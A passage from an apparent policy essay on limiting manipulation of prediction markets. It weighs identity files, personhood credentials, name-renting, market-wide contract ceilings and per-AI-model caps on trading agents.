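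Privacy is the main objection. People who bet a few dollars on an election would have their employer and home address in a government file next to their political bets. A leak would expose many people, since US prediction markets traded $120.7 billion in October 2026 alone. The CFTC could reduce this risk by collecting the files only for events that a small group can influence, but it would have to decide in advance which events those are.

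### Proof of personhood

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe a more private alternative in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from that issuer. The holder can then prove to a website that she is a person without revealing who she is. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so they can't combine their records to track her.

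A credential of this kind lets an exchange enforce one account per person, so someone with 1,000 agents would still have one allowance. But the feature that protects her privacy also prevents two exchanges from learning that they have the same customer, so she could hold 500 contracts on each. If several issuers operate independently, she may also be able to get a credential from each.

The trader could instead have a different pseudonym for each event, with every exchange seeing the same one. The exchanges could then add up her contracts on one election without learning her name or linking those contracts to her other bets. They would have to agree on which contracts concern the same event, and a trader could still spread her stake over related events.

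Personhood credentials also exclude some people, such as those who have no official documents, live far from an issuer or refuse to provide a fingerprint or eye scan. The credentials do not cover companies, so an exchange that wants to admit companies needs a separate check of who owns each one.

No credential prevents its holder from lending it to someone else. If people will lend their names for $10, then *i* is $10, no matter how reliable the eye scan is. Salomon submitted false Treasury bids in the names of real customers, who would have passed any test of personhood.

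Renting names does carry risks for the organizer. A winning account with 500 contracts contains $500, which legally belongs to the person who lent the name. That person might keep the money or report the scheme for a reward, and an organizer with 143 such accounts has to trust 143 people. A reward of more than $150 would exceed what the organizer could gain from any one account, so the organizer could not outbid it for everyone and still make a profit. The exchange would have to verify reports carefully, since a large reward would also attract false ones.

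### Limits on the whole market

An exchange can cap the total number of contracts on an event, which avoids having to work out who owns them. If manipulation costs $20,000 and adds 30 cents to the value of each contract, nobody can profit from it in a market with fewer than 66,667 contracts. This holds for one owner with many accounts, for a secret alliance and for copies that reason alike, provided they have no stakes outside the market.

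The ceiling has to cover all exchanges combined, so if five exchanges list the same event, each can allow only about 13,000 contracts. Like PredictIt's former limit on the number of traders, the ceiling can keep out people with new evidence. A manipulator could fill the market early to keep others from correcting the price. For the original $200 delay, the ceiling would be 666 contracts, so the whole market could pay out at most $666, and few people would study the project's schedule for a share of that amount.

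A ceiling for each AI model would be less drastic. An exchange could let all the agents running on the same model together hold at most, say, 10% of the contracts on one side of a market. If that also kept them to 10% of the money in the price formula, a 10-point error they all shared would move the price by one point. The exchange would have to know which model each agent uses, and owners would have a reason to misreport it when a popular model reached its ceiling. Owners who reported truthfully could be kept from trading because unrelated owners' agents had already used up the limit.
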